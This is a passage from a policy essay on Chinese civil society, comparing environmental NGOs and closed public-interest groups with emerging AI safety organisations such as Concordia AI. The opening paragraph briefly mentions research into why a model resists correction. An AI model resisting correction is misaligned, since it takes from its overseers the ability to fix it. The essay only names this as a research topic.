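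Progress on safety standards may be slow. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the standards committee TC260 set up a dedicated working group on AI safety only in March 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led safety benchmark, which the authorities began building that summer, addresses data leaks and hallucinations. Even a demanding standard would mostly create paid work checking for known failures. Finding out why a model resists correction takes longer, and no client needs the answer by a launch date.

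### Jobs outside the state

A Chinese graduate who cares about AI risk is expected to get a "real" job eventually, as Corvino puts it. In the West, such a person can join a small non-profit straight from university and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading lab thinks important. Many later take what they learned into companies or government. Without non-profit jobs like these, Chinese graduates have to satisfy an employer's or a professor's priorities from the start.

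Companies have started to offer an alternative. In October 2026 ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The News' *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that the team is to have computing power comparable to that of Seed's most advanced model-building teams, which no independent group in China could match. Its researchers would work on catastrophic risks, and Seed has promised to have outside institutions check its results. But ten posts will employ only a few of the people who want this work, and those hired will need ByteDance's permission to publish.

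Safety service firms also hire, but like the developers, they mostly want engineers. For graduates in law, philosophy or international relations, Concordia AI is still the obvious employer.

### Is money really the main problem?

Corvino writes that one or two Chinese billionaires could finance a sizeable field if they became seriously interested. That suggests China lacks interested billionaires more than it lacks money. In America, a few donors became convinced that AI was dangerous and then funded organisations, so a lack of funding is hard to separate from a lack of concern about the danger.

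Some evidence suggests that public concern is weaker in China. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund, told AFP that safety issues don't "go viral in public in China" as they do in America. In the same report, published by Hürriyet Daily News as *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse said Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, useful and manageable through regulation. Chinese-language articles about American essays on AI risk have still drawn huge numbers of readers, so people are at least curious. But curiosity doesn't necessarily lead to donations, and a rich person who expects regulators to manage the risk has little reason to pay for anyone else to study it.

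Disagreement with Western campaigners may limit funding more than indifference does. Kendra Schaefer, a policy analyst, argues in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal to slow down a "self-serving bid for profit". A Chinese group that wanted to slow development would therefore struggle to find a funder however rich the country became. This objection doesn't apply to groups that test models or improve their safeguards, but they are short of money too, which supports Corvino's argument.

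Fear of the law better explains other parts of the pattern, such as why research has grown in universities, which have official protection, and why companies fund them. Corvino includes the law in his explanation, writing that the rules make independent groups hard to fund "even if the money exists". If he is right, extra donations would mostly go to institutions that officials already trust, and the number of independent groups would barely change.

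State provision is the weakest of the rival explanations, although Chinese agencies are doing more every year and a donor might reasonably think the government has the problem in hand. Britain has one of the world's largest government AI safety institutes, yet private donors still pay for many safety organisations there. The British institute also gives grants to outside researchers, whereas Chinese state research money goes mostly to universities and state laboratories. A large government role need not drive out independent work if the government is willing to share the money or let others raise their own.

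Someone could test Corvino's thesis fairly cheaply by getting a Chinese foundation to host a special fund of a few million yuan for AI safety research, with no foreign money, and inviting applications from people without university posts. If good applicants came forward and officials left the fund alone, Corvino would be largely right. If no foundation would host the fund even with the money available, the law, or fear of it, would be the bigger obstacle.

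## How did Chinese environmental groups gain room to act?

Chinese environmentalists were looking for sponsors, money and a legal form nearly thirty years before anyone tried to start an AI safety group in China. By the mid-2000s they had helped halt a series of dams, and since 2015 some groups have been able to sue polluters. They gained this freedom partly because they had well-connected allies and leaders in Beijing also wanted less pollution. Officials could always withdraw it, and prosecutors and ministries now do much of the work the groups pioneered.

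### Two ways to become legal

Friends of Nature held its founding meeting in a Beijing park on 5 June 1993, according to Grassroots Justice Network. Its leader was Liang Congjie, a historian who taught at the Academy for Chinese Culture, a private institution. He was the grandson of Liang Qichao, a famous reformer of the late imperial period. Liang Congjie and his friends had seen Greenpeace on television and wondered why China had nothing like it, according to his obituary in the Taipei Times (2010).

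The Ministry of Civil Affairs refused the first application from the founders of Friends of Nature. The Independent reported that they applied again as a "secondary" organisation under Liang's academy, and the ministry approved them. The group registered on 31 March 1994. Its sponsor under the dual control system was Liang's own employer, and he told the newspaper that nobody interfered with him. InforMEA's *Friends of Nature* describes the group as a "private non-enterprise" body from 1994, but the national rules for that type of organisation date from 1998, so that status probably comes from a later registration.

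Friends of Nature chose early targets that national leaders had no wish to defend, and its campaigns helped Beijing enforce its own policies. It campaigned against poachers who killed Tibetan antelopes for their throat fur. In 1995 the wildlife photographer Xi Zhinong exposed county loggers in Yunnan whose work threatened the snub-nosed monkey. Newspapers and Friends of Nature took up the story, and commercial logging in the area eventually stopped, according to Dialogue Earth's *A chronology of public participation in China's sustainable development*.

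Liao Xiaoyi registered her group as a company instead, which was common. She had been a visiting scholar in North Carolina, and came home to found Global Village of Beijing in 1996, mostly with American money, according to E Magazine's *Sheri Liao, China's Green Fighter*. CECC's *Director of Chinese NGO highlights difficulties faced by Chinese* (2005), which summarises an interview with her, notes that the tax status of groups registered as businesses was then unclear. Some found a friendly tax officer who would stamp their forms "tax exempt", while others worried that the authorities could close them for posing as non-profits.

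Global Village taught people to recycle, set up a "green community" in a Beijing neighbourhood, and urged offices not to cool their rooms below 26 degrees. It also trained organisers. Song Qinghua joined in 1997 and left five years later to found Shining Stone Community Action, which helps residents and local officials plan services together. She too had to register her group as a company. The authorities let it become a registered non-profit in 2009, after seven years of work in Beijing, according to *Let Many Civil Societies Bloom* (Teets, 2013). By then it had trained staff in many local government offices, so officials already knew its work.

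### The Nu River campaign

The Nu River rises in Tibet and flows through Yunnan into Myanmar, where it is called the Salween. In 2003 planners proposed 13 dams on it. The office promoting the dams said they would bring the local administration about $326 million a year, according to Global Greengrants Fund's *China proposed dam project suspended for now* (2005). UNESCO made the area a World Heritage Site in July 2003, weeks before the national planning commission took up the proposal.

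Resistance began inside the government, where the State Environmental Protection Administration, then a weak agency, objected that the planners had not done the environmental impact assessment required by a law in force from September 2003. One of its officials alerted Wang Yongchen, a radio journalist and founder of the group Green Earth Volunteers. She had run a monthly salon for environmental reporters since 2000, so she already knew the people who could spread the news.

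Wang organised seminars and a petition, and in 2004 took reporters on a nine-day trip along the river, according to International Rivers' *Wang Yongchen, A Warrior for China's Free Flowing Rivers*. Ma's *Promoting River Protection in China* describes hundreds of stories and broadcasts within weeks of the first journalists' visit, many of them about the missing assessment. Green groups formed the China Rivers Network to hold photo exhibitions and petition national leaders. In Yunnan, Yu Xiaogang's group Green Watershed worked with villagers who would have to move.

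Wen Jiabao, the premier, then suspended the project in a written instruction that cited the high level of public concern and asked for more research before a "scientific decision". Yardley (2004), in *Beijing suspends plan for large dam*, reported in April of that year that most opponents had thought the decision to build the dams was final. Ma dates the order to February 2005, which must be a mistake if it is the same order. Wen had other reasons to hesitate, since the dams would have stood in an earthquake zone and people downstream in Myanmar and Thailand depended on the river. But the wording of his instruction suggests that the publicity mattered.

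A similar campaign at Tiger Leaping Gorge, on another river in Yunnan, shows how news could reach China's leaders. A journalist's article reported that a company was building the Jinanqiao dam illegally and that nobody had told 100,000 local people what would happen to them. Li Xiaoxi, who taught at an air force college, knew an official in Wen's office and rang him the next day. The official had already read the article. Dialogue Earth reports that Wen soon ordered a halt while the planning commission investigated. The company later finished the dam.

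The campaigners had won a pause on the Nu. In August 2005 a broad coalition was still pressing the government over the project, and the government never published the full assessment. The Taipei Times (2013) reported that officials revived the dam plans early that year, shortly before Wen retired. The national hydropower plan for 2016–20 then left the dams out, and none of the 13 is known to have been built. Companies did build many small power stations on the tributaries, which attracted far less attention than the main river.

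Some campaigners faced repercussions for their part in the campaign. Yu came under official pressure after the suspension, and Energy Daily saw his case as a warning that the line between helping the government and interfering with it was thin. Wang told the same outlet that groups could demand that officials follow legal procedures, but could do nothing if the officials declined. Global Greengrants Fund, an American charity, had openly funded part of the campaign. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a group could hardly accept such funding today for a dispute over national energy policy.

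### Pollution maps and foreign brands

Ma Jun, the former journalist who wrote that account of the Nu campaign and a book on China's water crisis, founded the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE) in Beijing in 2006. Local environment bureaus already published the names of factories that broke pollution limits, but the notices were scattered across many websites and newspapers, and hardly anyone read them. IPE's staff collected them in one database and plotted them on a map that anyone could search. In May 2008 new national rules required officials to disclose more environmental information, which gave IPE more to collect.

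The institute then found a use for the map that didn't depend on Chinese courts or protests. A foreign clothing or electronics brand could compare its list of suppliers with the database. If a supplier such as a dye works appeared there, the brand could ask for an explanation and threaten to take its orders elsewhere. To clear its record, the factory had to explain the violation and show that it had fixed the problem, usually by accepting an outside audit that green groups could observe. Some brands resisted. Apple at first would not discuss its suppliers with the campaigners. They published critical reports about those suppliers in 2011, and Apple agreed to joint audits the following year.

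IPE's accusations were hard to dispute because they came from the government's own records. A factory owner who called them false was calling his local environment bureau's records false. The work also helped Beijing, which had long struggled to make local bureaus act against firms that paid local taxes. IPE and an American partner, the Natural Resources Defense Council, ranked cities by how much they disclosed, so a bureau that published little stood out.

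The same dependence on official data limits what IPE can do. If a bureau protects a polluter by never recording its violations, those violations don't appear on the map. A cement plant that sells only to builders in its own province also faces little pressure from foreign brands. The method works best for export industries in places where officials already keep fairly honest records.

### Going to court

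Friends of Nature sued over chromium waste in Qujing, Yunnan, in 2011, when it was unclear whether a group that had suffered no harm could sue. The revised Environmental Protection Law, in force from January 2015, settled that question. Article 58 let an organisation sue a polluter on the public's behalf, though not profit from the case, if it had registered with the civil affairs authorities of at least a large city and had worked on environmental protection for five years in a row without breaking the law.

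Officials estimated at the time that about 700 groups met these conditions, but only a small number ever sued. Unregistered groups did not qualify, nor did groups registered as companies, as Global Village had been. Courts also read the rule as allowing suits against polluters but not against the government departments that failed to stop them.

Friends of Nature and a local group, Fujian Green Home, brought the first important case in January 2015. They sued four men whose illegal quarrying had destroyed nearly two hectares of hillside woodland near Nanping, in Fujian province. That October the court ordered the men to replant it or pay about 1.1 million yuan for someone else to do so. They also had to pay 1.27 million yuan for what the public had lost while the forest was gone, such as cleaner water and habitat for wildlife. The provincial high court upheld the judgment. However, the defendants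 were small operators, and the case did not embarrass any local government.

The Changzhou case was much harder. In 2015 a secondary school in Changzhou, Jiangsu, moved to a new campus next to land where three chemical plants had stood. Pupils fell ill, and in April 2016 state television reported that hundreds had abnormal medical results. Friends of Nature and the China Biodiversity Conservation and Green Development Foundation sued the plants' owners, asking them to pay for the clean-up and apologise.

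In January 2017 the Changzhou court rejected the suit, reasoning that the city government had taken back the land and was already dealing with the pollution. It also ordered the two groups to pay the court fee of about 1.89 million yuan. Chinese courts base such fees on the sum in dispute, and the groups had put the clean-up at 370 million yuan. For claims of that size the fee is half a per cent of the claim plus 41,800 yuan. The court had therefore charged the groups as if they were a business suing for its own gain, and they risked a larger fee if they alleged worse pollution.

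The groups appealed, and in December 2018 the Jiangsu high court largely reversed the decision. It held the companies responsible for the pollution, ordered them to apologise in the national press and pay the groups' legal costs, and cancelled the large fee, which could have ruined the groups. It did not make the companies pay for the clean-up because the government was carrying it out, so taxpayers still bore the cost. For almost two years before the reversal, any other group considering a large claim had seen how much it might have to pay.

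Environmental groups still file lawsuits. InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 259* (2025) presents a model judgment on when a court may let a plaintiff withdraw, from a suit by a small Beijing institute against a steel company in Jiangsu. A judge can now ask whether withdrawal would harm the public interest, which matters for independence because a group under pressure from a company or an official might otherwise drop its case quietly.

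### Why did the party-state put up with this?

Scholars have given three well-known answers. In work published from the early 2000s, Peter Ho, a Dutch scholar of China, called the pattern "embedded activism" because activists were part of the system they wanted to change. Many were professors, journalists or party members with friends in ministries. They used official slogans, avoided open opposition and censored themselves. These ties limited them but also gave them access and protection that an opposition movement could not have had. Liang's family name, Wang's contacts at the environment agency and Li's telephone call fit this account closely.

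Ho's explanation works less well for people without such friends. Spires (2011), in *Contingent Symbiosis and Civil Society in an Authoritarian State*, studied groups that were unregistered or registered as businesses and that worked on AIDS, labour, schooling and other social problems. Most had no official backing, and many were technically illegal. He concluded that they survived because the state was divided and badly informed.

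Local officials earn promotion by satisfying their superiors, so a group that solves a problem cheaply is useful to them. One group that Spires met sent student volunteers to teach in poor villages. Some village officials welcomed the volunteers and told their superiors that they had "mobilized" them themselves. Others turned them away, perhaps because visitors might notice that school funds were missing. Censorship also helped unregistered groups, because when editors wouldn't print stories about them, higher officials didn't learn that they existed. Activists told Spires in almost identical words that a group could do anything as long as it stayed small. The arrangement was "contingent" because either side could end it, though only officials could close a group down.

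Jessica Teets, an American political scientist, saw a more deliberate policy. She interviewed over 100 officials, academics and group leaders in four provinces between 2006 and 2010. Local governments were responsible for about 70 per cent of public spending but could not fund everything Beijing asked of them, so they had good reason to work with groups. As local governments gained experience, she argued, they learned that groups were useful and that they could steer them without closing them. She called the result "consultative authoritarianism".

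The state mostly steered groups indirectly. In 2010 Beijing's city government offered 300 million yuan (about US$44 million) in grants for social projects and made registration easier for groups it liked. When Oxfam, the international charity, tried to bring student volunteers together with migrant workers, the education ministry told Beijing's universities to stop cooperating with it. Oxfam ran out of volunteers and dropped the project, but its work on poverty continued.

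The three scholars agree that green groups and charities were not about to make China democratic, but they disagree about what keeps a group safe. If Ho is right, a group should make friends in government, and a prominent group with good friends there may be safer than an obscure one. Spires's evidence suggests that attracting attention puts a group at risk, because it was protected by officials not knowing about it. He did find groups that combined the two approaches. One environmental group in the southwest had studied people displaced by a dam. Its leader got his report to central officials through better-connected groups in Beijing, and the province then found another $9 million for resettlement.

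Teets and Spires differ over how much officials know about the groups. Teets argues that officials know roughly what the groups do and choose to encourage it, so better information should lead to more refined control. Spires argues that much of the groups' space exists because nobody senior is looking, so better information should shrink it. His theory does not easily explain IPE, which works entirely through publicity, and hers does not easily explain the small companies and unregistered circles, since many of them had no dealings with officials who could have steered them. Each theory probably describes the groups its author studied better than it describes the rest.

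Later events give a rough test of these accounts. Teets expected Beijing's softer methods to spread nationwide within a year or so, but a later Teets essay, *Consultative Authoritarianism*, treats the 2016 charity and overseas NGO laws as a change of direction under Xi Jinping. The campaigns against unregistered groups and "zombie" organisations also fit Spires's warning about what happens once officials start to look. *Will There Be a Civil Society in the Xi Jinping Era?* (2021) found scholars still divided, with some describing the harshest crackdown since 1989 and others a relationship that groups and officials continue to negotiate. Green groups have fared better than most, which gives some support to Ho.

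### What the state now does itself

The biggest change in the courts since 2015 is that the state has become the main defender of the public interest. Prosecutors began bringing public-interest cases in a pilot that year and nationwide in 2017. By July 2026 they had handled more than 600,000 environmental cases, about 47 per cent of all their public-interest cases, according to China Daily's *Administrative public interest litigation boosts eco-governance* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top procuratorate vows high-quality case handling* (2026) reports 73,000 environmental cases since the start of 2025, of which 61,000 concerned government bodies and 12,000 concerned polluters or other private parties.

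Across all subjects, prosecutors opened more than 120,000 cases involving government bodies in 2025 but took only about 1,100 of them, fewer than 1%, to court, according to China Daily's *Public interest litigation plays prominent role in China's governance* (2025). In most of the others they sent a formal recommendation, and the department presumably complied or persuaded them that it had. Even so, prosecutors file far more lawsuits than green groups do. They have investigators and public money, and they don't risk being charged a court fee of 1.89 million yuan.

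Most of the prosecutors' work is new rather than taken from the groups, which had never had a secure right to sue a government department. But a local environment bureau that once worried about journalists and campaigners now answers mainly to another part of the state, and the public may never see the prosecutors' recommendation. The legislature is writing a separate law for prosecutors' cases. *Procuratorial Public Interest Litigation Law* (Wei, 2026) compares the first draft with the second, from June 2026. The draft lists environmental protection first among the fields it covers.

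Campaigns have moved in the same direction. From May 2026 to April 2027, prosecutors are pursuing farm waste, sewage, mine tailings and illegal dumping along the Yangtze, according to China Daily's *SPP cracks down on Yangtze belt pollution* (2026). The top prosecutors opened their own case over Nansi Lake, where pollution crossed provincial borders and fragmented local government had failed to control it. Twenty years earlier, perhaps only a coalition of volunteers and reporters would have had a reason to connect pollution in one province with factories in the next.

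The groups' funding has changed too. Friends of Nature and Global Village both began with mostly Western money. A later China Development Brief profile lists Global Village's main funders as the One Foundation, a Chinese charity, and the China Sustainable Energy Program, which has American roots. The Ford Foundation paid for Shining Stone's first training courses in 2002, but Chinese organisations have more recently named it among the donors withdrawing or cutting back. Nobody publishes a total for foreign grants to Chinese green groups, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Money from domestic donors is easier to accept, but those donors seldom want to pay for a lawsuit against a large employer.

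The groups that still go to court have become more selective. Xia and Wang, who compared suits by non-profits with those by prosecutors, found that the non-profits concentrate on new issues and prominent defendants, where one case can have a wider effect. Friends of Nature, for example, sued the state grid company's branch in Gansu for failing to buy all the wind and solar power available to it while still buying from coal plants. The two sides settled in 2023, about seven years after the suit began, and the company promised to invest in the lines and equipment needed to carry more renewable power.

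## Why were other Chinese public-interest groups closed, and does the comparison with AI safety hold?

In 2015, while environmental groups were bringing their first lawsuits under the new law, police were raiding other Chinese non-profits and arresting their staff. The authorities usually accused these groups of breaking rules on registration, printing or public order. People who worked in the groups and scholars who studied them mostly give other reasons. The Transition Institute, Yirenping, the Guangdong labour groups and the Unirule Institute of Economics are four well-documented cases. Several of these groups were closed even though they were moderate and expert, and worked on problems the party said it wanted to solve. AI safety groups resemble them in some ways, but they don't organise aggrieved people, and officials currently want their advice.

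### The Transition Institute

Guo Yushan and several colleagues founded this Beijing think tank in March 2007 and registered it as a consulting company. It studied subjects such as the taxi trade, tax reform and unequal access to schools, and wrote for economists and policymakers. The authorities shut it down in July 2013, according to *Friend or Foe?* (Yuen, 2015). Guo told Radio Free Asia that about 20 people from the civil affairs bureau had come and said the think tank had failed to register (*Beijing Social Think-Tank Shut Down Amid Crackdown*). "But in fact, we did set up as a company," he said.

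The staff kept working for another year. In October 2014 police detained Guo for "picking quarrels and provoking troubles", a vague offence often used against activists. By the following April they were instead accusing him and a colleague, He Zhengjun, of illegal business operation. *The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's Recommendation for the Indictment* (2015), a police document published in translation by the Canadian group Probe International, says the institute illegally printed 19,000 copies of books and reports over about seven years. It also lists foreign funders, including two German foundations, the American embassy and Probe International.

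Eight former staff members disputed the accusation of illegal business in Probe International's *An Open Letter to Procuratorate of Haidian District* (2015). They argued that they had given the reports away, so they were not running a business. They also said that security officers had visited the office and seen the research, that universities, companies and government departments all handed out printed material in the same way, and that foreign partners had no say in the institute's work. Their account is partisan, but the police document contains no allegation that anyone made a profit.

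Jacobs (2015), in *China Releases Scholar Who Helped Activist Gain Asylum in U.S*, thought the most likely cause was something Guo had done outside the institute. In 2012 he helped Chen Guangcheng, a blind legal activist, escape from house arrest in Shandong and reach the American embassy, which deeply embarrassed the government. The police later warned Guo that he would be punished for it. They released Guo and He on bail in September 2015 but did not drop the charges.

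Zeng (2015), in *Guo Yushan and the predicament of NGOs in China*, puts more weight on changes in the police. Guo had long bargained with them, accepting house arrest and forced trips out of Beijing so that the institute could stay open. She argues that a younger generation of officers treated "maintaining stability" as a business with output to increase, and no longer cared how cooperative a group was. This may explain why bargaining stopped working, but it doesn't explain why the police picked Guo, whereas Chen's escape does.

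### Yirenping

Beijing Yirenping Center, founded in 2006, fought discrimination against people with hepatitis B, HIV and disabilities, often in court. In March 2015 police detained five feminists who had planned to hand out leaflets and stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. Three of them worked or had worked for Yirenping, which campaigned for their release. On 24 March police raided Yirenping's office and took its computers.

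The five came home on bail in mid-April. The next day, according to Reuters, a foreign ministry spokesman said that Yirenping was "suspected of violating the law" and would be punished, but did not say which law or what the punishment would be. Beijing Yirenping Center replied in its *Response to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs Accusation against Yirenping* (2015) that police had watched it closely for nine years without ever pointing out anything illegal. It also noted that the party's Central Committee had recently called for an end to all employment discrimination, which was Yirenping's cause.

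In June police in Guangdong detained two activists connected with Yirenping, again for "illegal business operations", and released them a month later. Amnesty International's *Two activists released in China* (2015) attributed the detentions solely to that connection. Yirenping's co-founder, Lu Jun, was in the United States during the raid and stayed there. He had previously avoided publicity, but "when I wasn't talking, they still detained my colleagues," he said in the profile *Meet Lu Jun, One of China's Most Wanted Social Activists*.

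### The Guangdong labour groups

On 3 December 2015 police in Guangzhou and Foshan detained at least 18 people from several groups that helped migrant workers. The best-known group was the Panyu Workers' Centre, run by Zeng Feiyang, a former lawyer. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Guangdong Authorities Arrest Labor Rights Advocates* (2016), state media accused him of taking workers' money, which several workers denied, and called the centre an "illegal organization" with foreign funding. In September 2016 a court gave Zeng a suspended three-year sentence for gathering a crowd to disturb public order, and two colleagues suspended 18-month sentences. A fourth man, Meng Han, went to prison for 21 months.

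Zeng told the court that "overseas organisations hostile to China" had trained and paid him to incite workers. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group, had provided most of the centre's funding and training. The Bulletin's director told Hong Kong Free Press (2016) that he didn't believe a word of the confession, since the defendants had spent months in custody without seeing lawyers or family.

Franceschini and Lin (2019) interviewed activists and workers and concluded that a change in the labour groups' methods was one of the main causes of the closures. Foreign money can't be the whole explanation, because labour groups had relied on it since the 1990s. Most of them ran classes and helped individual workers use the law, which officials could see as a way of keeping disputes off the streets. No more than five had begun to help whole workforces elect representatives and bargain with their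 employers. The Panyu centre did this at Lide, a shoe factory that planned to move, and the workers won after 14 months. State media later made the Lide dispute a central part of their attack on Zeng. China Labour Bulletin also counted more strikes across the country, from 656 in 2013 to 2,774 in 2015, though part of the increase may reflect better reporting.

Franceschini and Nesossi (2018), in *State Repression of Chinese Labor NGOs*, found that other labour groups survived by going back to individual legal cases or moving into corporate social responsibility. Activists had learned to live with evictions and beatings, and they estimated that Guangdong had more groups after a wave of repression in 2012 than before it. They were more afraid of losing foreign income under the new laws.

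### Unirule

The Unirule Institute of Economics, founded in Beijing in 1993 by Mao Yushi and others, argued for free markets. For years officials found its ideas helpful, or at least harmless, according to the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *The shutdown of a liberal think tank is a huge setback* (2019). In January 2017 officials closed its website, telling Mao only that it had broken the law, according to Fox News' *Liberal think tank is latest to be silenced in China*.

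In July 2018 the company managing the office lease of Unirule, an independent think tank, locked the office door and welded it shut, briefly trapping some staff inside. The China Project's *Beijing closes office of liberal-leaning think tank Unirule* (2018) quotes the director, Sheng Hong, who thought the landlord was acting under official pressure. Later that year the city revoked Unirule's business licence because it had run six online classes since 2014 without the education bureau's approval, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Revokes Business License of Independent Think-Tank Unirule*. Officials had just stopped Sheng from leaving the country, citing "national security".

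Bloomberg's *China's Crackdown on Dissent Claims Free-Market Think Tank* reports that district officials declared in 2019 that Unirule was operating without authorisation. On 26 August Unirule announced that it would stop work. Wong (2019), in *A Rare Champion of Pro-Market Policies to Close in China*, reports that it planned to challenge the orders legally while liquidating its parent company. Of the four cases, the motive is clearest in this one, because Unirule's views had hardly changed in 26 years but the leadership had become much less willing to hear them.

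### How company registration was used against them

A company is the easiest legal form for a small AI safety group, but being companies also gave officials grounds to act against the Transition Institute and Unirule. Civil affairs officials could call such a group an unregistered non-profit, the market regulator could revoke its licence for work outside its approved scope, and the police could treat its free reports as an illegal business. An AI safety group may well give courses or print its research, and could then run into the same rules.

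Beijing had tried to close this loophole before. In March 2005, according to Wan's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (2015), the city's business regulators told research institutes registered as companies to move to the civil affairs system if their names or main activities involved "philosophy" or "social sciences". Those that did not move would have to change their names, narrow their work or lose their registration. Wan, who ran an AIDS group, renamed his an "information consulting center". Many other groups carried on as companies, including Red Maple, a women's hotline that took foreign grants. Company registration therefore gives officials a ready excuse to act against a group, but they often don't use it.

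A technical focus doesn't protect a group from closure either. Forkast's *China closes high-profile blockchain center, citing 'registration' issues* reports that Beijing's civil affairs bureau shut the China Blockchain Application Center over its registration, although a finance museum had sponsored it and its board included well-known founders of cryptocurrency exchanges. Officials were suspicious of cryptocurrency at the time, which probably mattered more than the registration issue.

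### Which features were dangerous?

Each feature that might explain these closures also appears among groups that survived.

| Feature | Among the four cases | Survivors with the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign funding | Transition Institute and the labour groups | Friends of Nature in its early years; Red Maple |
| Organising across cities | Yirenping and its sister groups | The Nu River campaigners |
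| Legal action | Yirenping; labour groups, mostly against employers | Friends of Nature, even against a state company |
| Public criticism of policy | Transition Institute and Unirule | The Nu River campaigners |
| Prominent leaders | All four | Liang Congjie and Ma Jun |

Foreign funding was too common among independent groups of that period to explain which ones the police chose. It did shape the accusations, since the police listed the Transition Institute's donors and Zeng Feiyang blamed his donors in his confession. But Beijing's police registered offices for the Ford Foundation and the Environmental Defense Fund on the same day in June 2017, according to ChinaFile's *Qinghai Public Security Bureau Meets with Foreign NGOs* (2017). Officials evidently objected more to foreign money they didn't supervise than to foreign money in general.

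Legal action looks the least dangerous of the five. Helping one worker sue an employer was the safer part of the labour groups' work, and neither think tank became known through court cases. Prominence drew attention to all four groups, but it also helped environmentalists reach ministers.

The ability to bring people together explains more of the closures. It fits the labour groups, Yirenping's feminist network and the Liren libraries, a chain that lent free books to rural children and closed in September 2014 after repeated inspections. Lending books isn't sensitive, but Yuen suggests that Liren's spread across remote regions may have alarmed officials. Song (2014) blames official suspicion that public-service groups were a channel for foreign forces. The point about reach also applies to *Under the Dome*, a film about smog released in February 2015. The environment minister praised it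 and it drew more than 150 million views within three days, but censors then took it down.

Unirule published papers and held conferences, so organising doesn't explain its closure. The better explanation is that the party narrowed the range of acceptable opinion. Four closures and a few famous survivors are too few cases to prove any of this, and they leave out any groups that closed quietly under pressure.

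Earlier scholars had described a system of "graduated controls", in which officials welcomed groups that provided services, watched those that did advocacy on safe subjects, and suppressed those working on sensitive ones. Yuen feared in 2015 that the middle category was disappearing and that the state had come to see groups only as friends or foes. Environmental groups have continued to sue polluters since then, so he was too pessimistic about at least that field. But a safe subject can become sensitive, and the groups working on it have little control over when.

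### How AI safety groups compare

AI safety groups, like environmental ones, offer technical knowledge about a danger that China's leaders acknowledge. Xi Jinping has spoken of "loss of control", and Concordia AI sits on committees that help to write the rules. This is probably a stronger position than the Transition Institute's, because the institute wrote advice that policymakers had not asked for. But official support for a cause does not always protect the groups pursuing it. The party endorsed Yirenping's cause only months before the raid, but the police disliked the group's methods.

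The risks these groups study have few identifiable victims, so there are no injured workers or displaced villagers to organise. Organising people with a shared grievance was the feature most closely linked to the arrests in Guangdong. The groups also lack the witnesses and public sympathy that helped to stop the dams. A group that took up job losses from AI, by contrast, would have people to organise, and would be working in a field where the party allows only its own trade union.

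AI safety groups also have less information to publish that officials can't dispute. Ma Jun's pollution maps republished the government's own records. Chinese regulators receive a safety report on every registered chatbot, but outsiders can't read those reports, so Concordia has to test models itself and can't cite official records if a developer disputes its scores.

No Chinese law lets a non-profit sue a developer over catastrophic risk, as Article 58 of the Environmental Protection Law lets environmental groups sue polluters. The closures suggest that a right to sue would do little to protect AI safety groups from being shut down, but without it they can only try to persuade officials, and have no other recourse if officials stop listening.

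AI firms are also in a different political position from polluters. When green groups attacked a polluter, they were usually helping Beijing against a local government that protected the company. The leading AI developers are national champions in a contest with the United States, so a damaging report about one of them may displease Beijing itself. A Chinese group that called for slower development would be repeating what some American executives say, and someone could easily present that as serving foreign interests. Officials invoked national security against Sheng Hong, an economist, and could do so much more easily against someone who discusses the weaknesses of Chinese models with foreigners.

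The state also intends to lead AI safety, as it does labour. But the party's trade union has a legal monopoly, and the Panyu centre competed with it by doing the union's job. No organisation has a legal monopoly on AI safety. State laboratories publish jointly with Concordia, and CnAISDA, the official network, is short of staff, so for now an outside group that can write and test is more a help than a rival. Independent groups could be useful for years, or only until the state institutions can do the work themselves.

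### Adviser or security risk?

Both readings are reasonable. Experts who help officials with a problem the officials care about have allies in the system, and the closures show that criticism and mobilisation were riskier for groups than giving advice. But AI matters far more to national security than taxis or hepatitis. Contact with foreigners is also a large part of what some AI safety groups do, and the police listed such contact as a damaging detail in the Transition Institute's file.

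The survival of AI safety groups so far does little to favour either reading. The Transition Institute had been open for six years when officials first shut it, Yirenping for nearly nine when police raided it, and Unirule for 26 when it gave up. Concordia is roughly as old as the Transition Institute was then. Nobody has reported the closure of an AI safety group on the mainland, but few groups exist and most avoid anything that would provoke officials.

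Concordia keeping its committee seats after publishing a finding that embarrassed a leading Chinese developer or contradicted a ministry would be strong evidence for the protective view. It would also be strong evidence if a government department agreed to sponsor a second independent group, or if an existing group kept its access after the officials who knew it had moved to other jobs.

The security view would gain support if the authorities began to enforce ordinary rules selectively, for example by inspecting an AI safety group's licence, taxes or courses while ignoring similar companies. Travel bans on staff, police questions about meetings abroad, or state media describing such groups as agents of containment would be stronger signs, because all three appeared in some form in the earlier cases. A group quietly dropping its foreign partners would be harder to interpret, because it might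 have been warned or might have found enough work at home.

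## What do these groups do between Chinese and Western AI safety communities?

Much of Concordia AI's work involves contact with foreigners, which police listed against the Transition Institute. Concordia is an intermediary between Chinese and Western communities. Intermediaries can explain each side's documents to the other, introduce people, host meetings, speak about one side in the other's forums, and carry proposals. Translators and newsletter writers do much of the explaining, but Concordia seems to be the only independent group in mainland China with a public record of doing all five. Many of these contacts would probably continue without Concordia, and few have produced a result that outsiders can check.

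### Explaining documents and introducing people

The first *State of AI Safety in China* report, which Tse handed out at the British summit in November 2023, could have helped foreigners interpret what they heard there. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, told the opening session that AI must stay under human control, according to Concordia's spring 2024 report. A reader of the first report would have known which Chinese laboratories were working on that problem. The report can't have helped China get invited, because British ministers had confirmed the invitation in September and the report came out in October.

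Concordia's staff now explain new documents within days. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI safety framework, which covers AI agents, cyber threats from the most advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia described the framework to foreign reporters as a kind of map of AI risks, with an outline of how to respond to them. Wagner thought Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assume, according to Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine*, a Bosnian news report.

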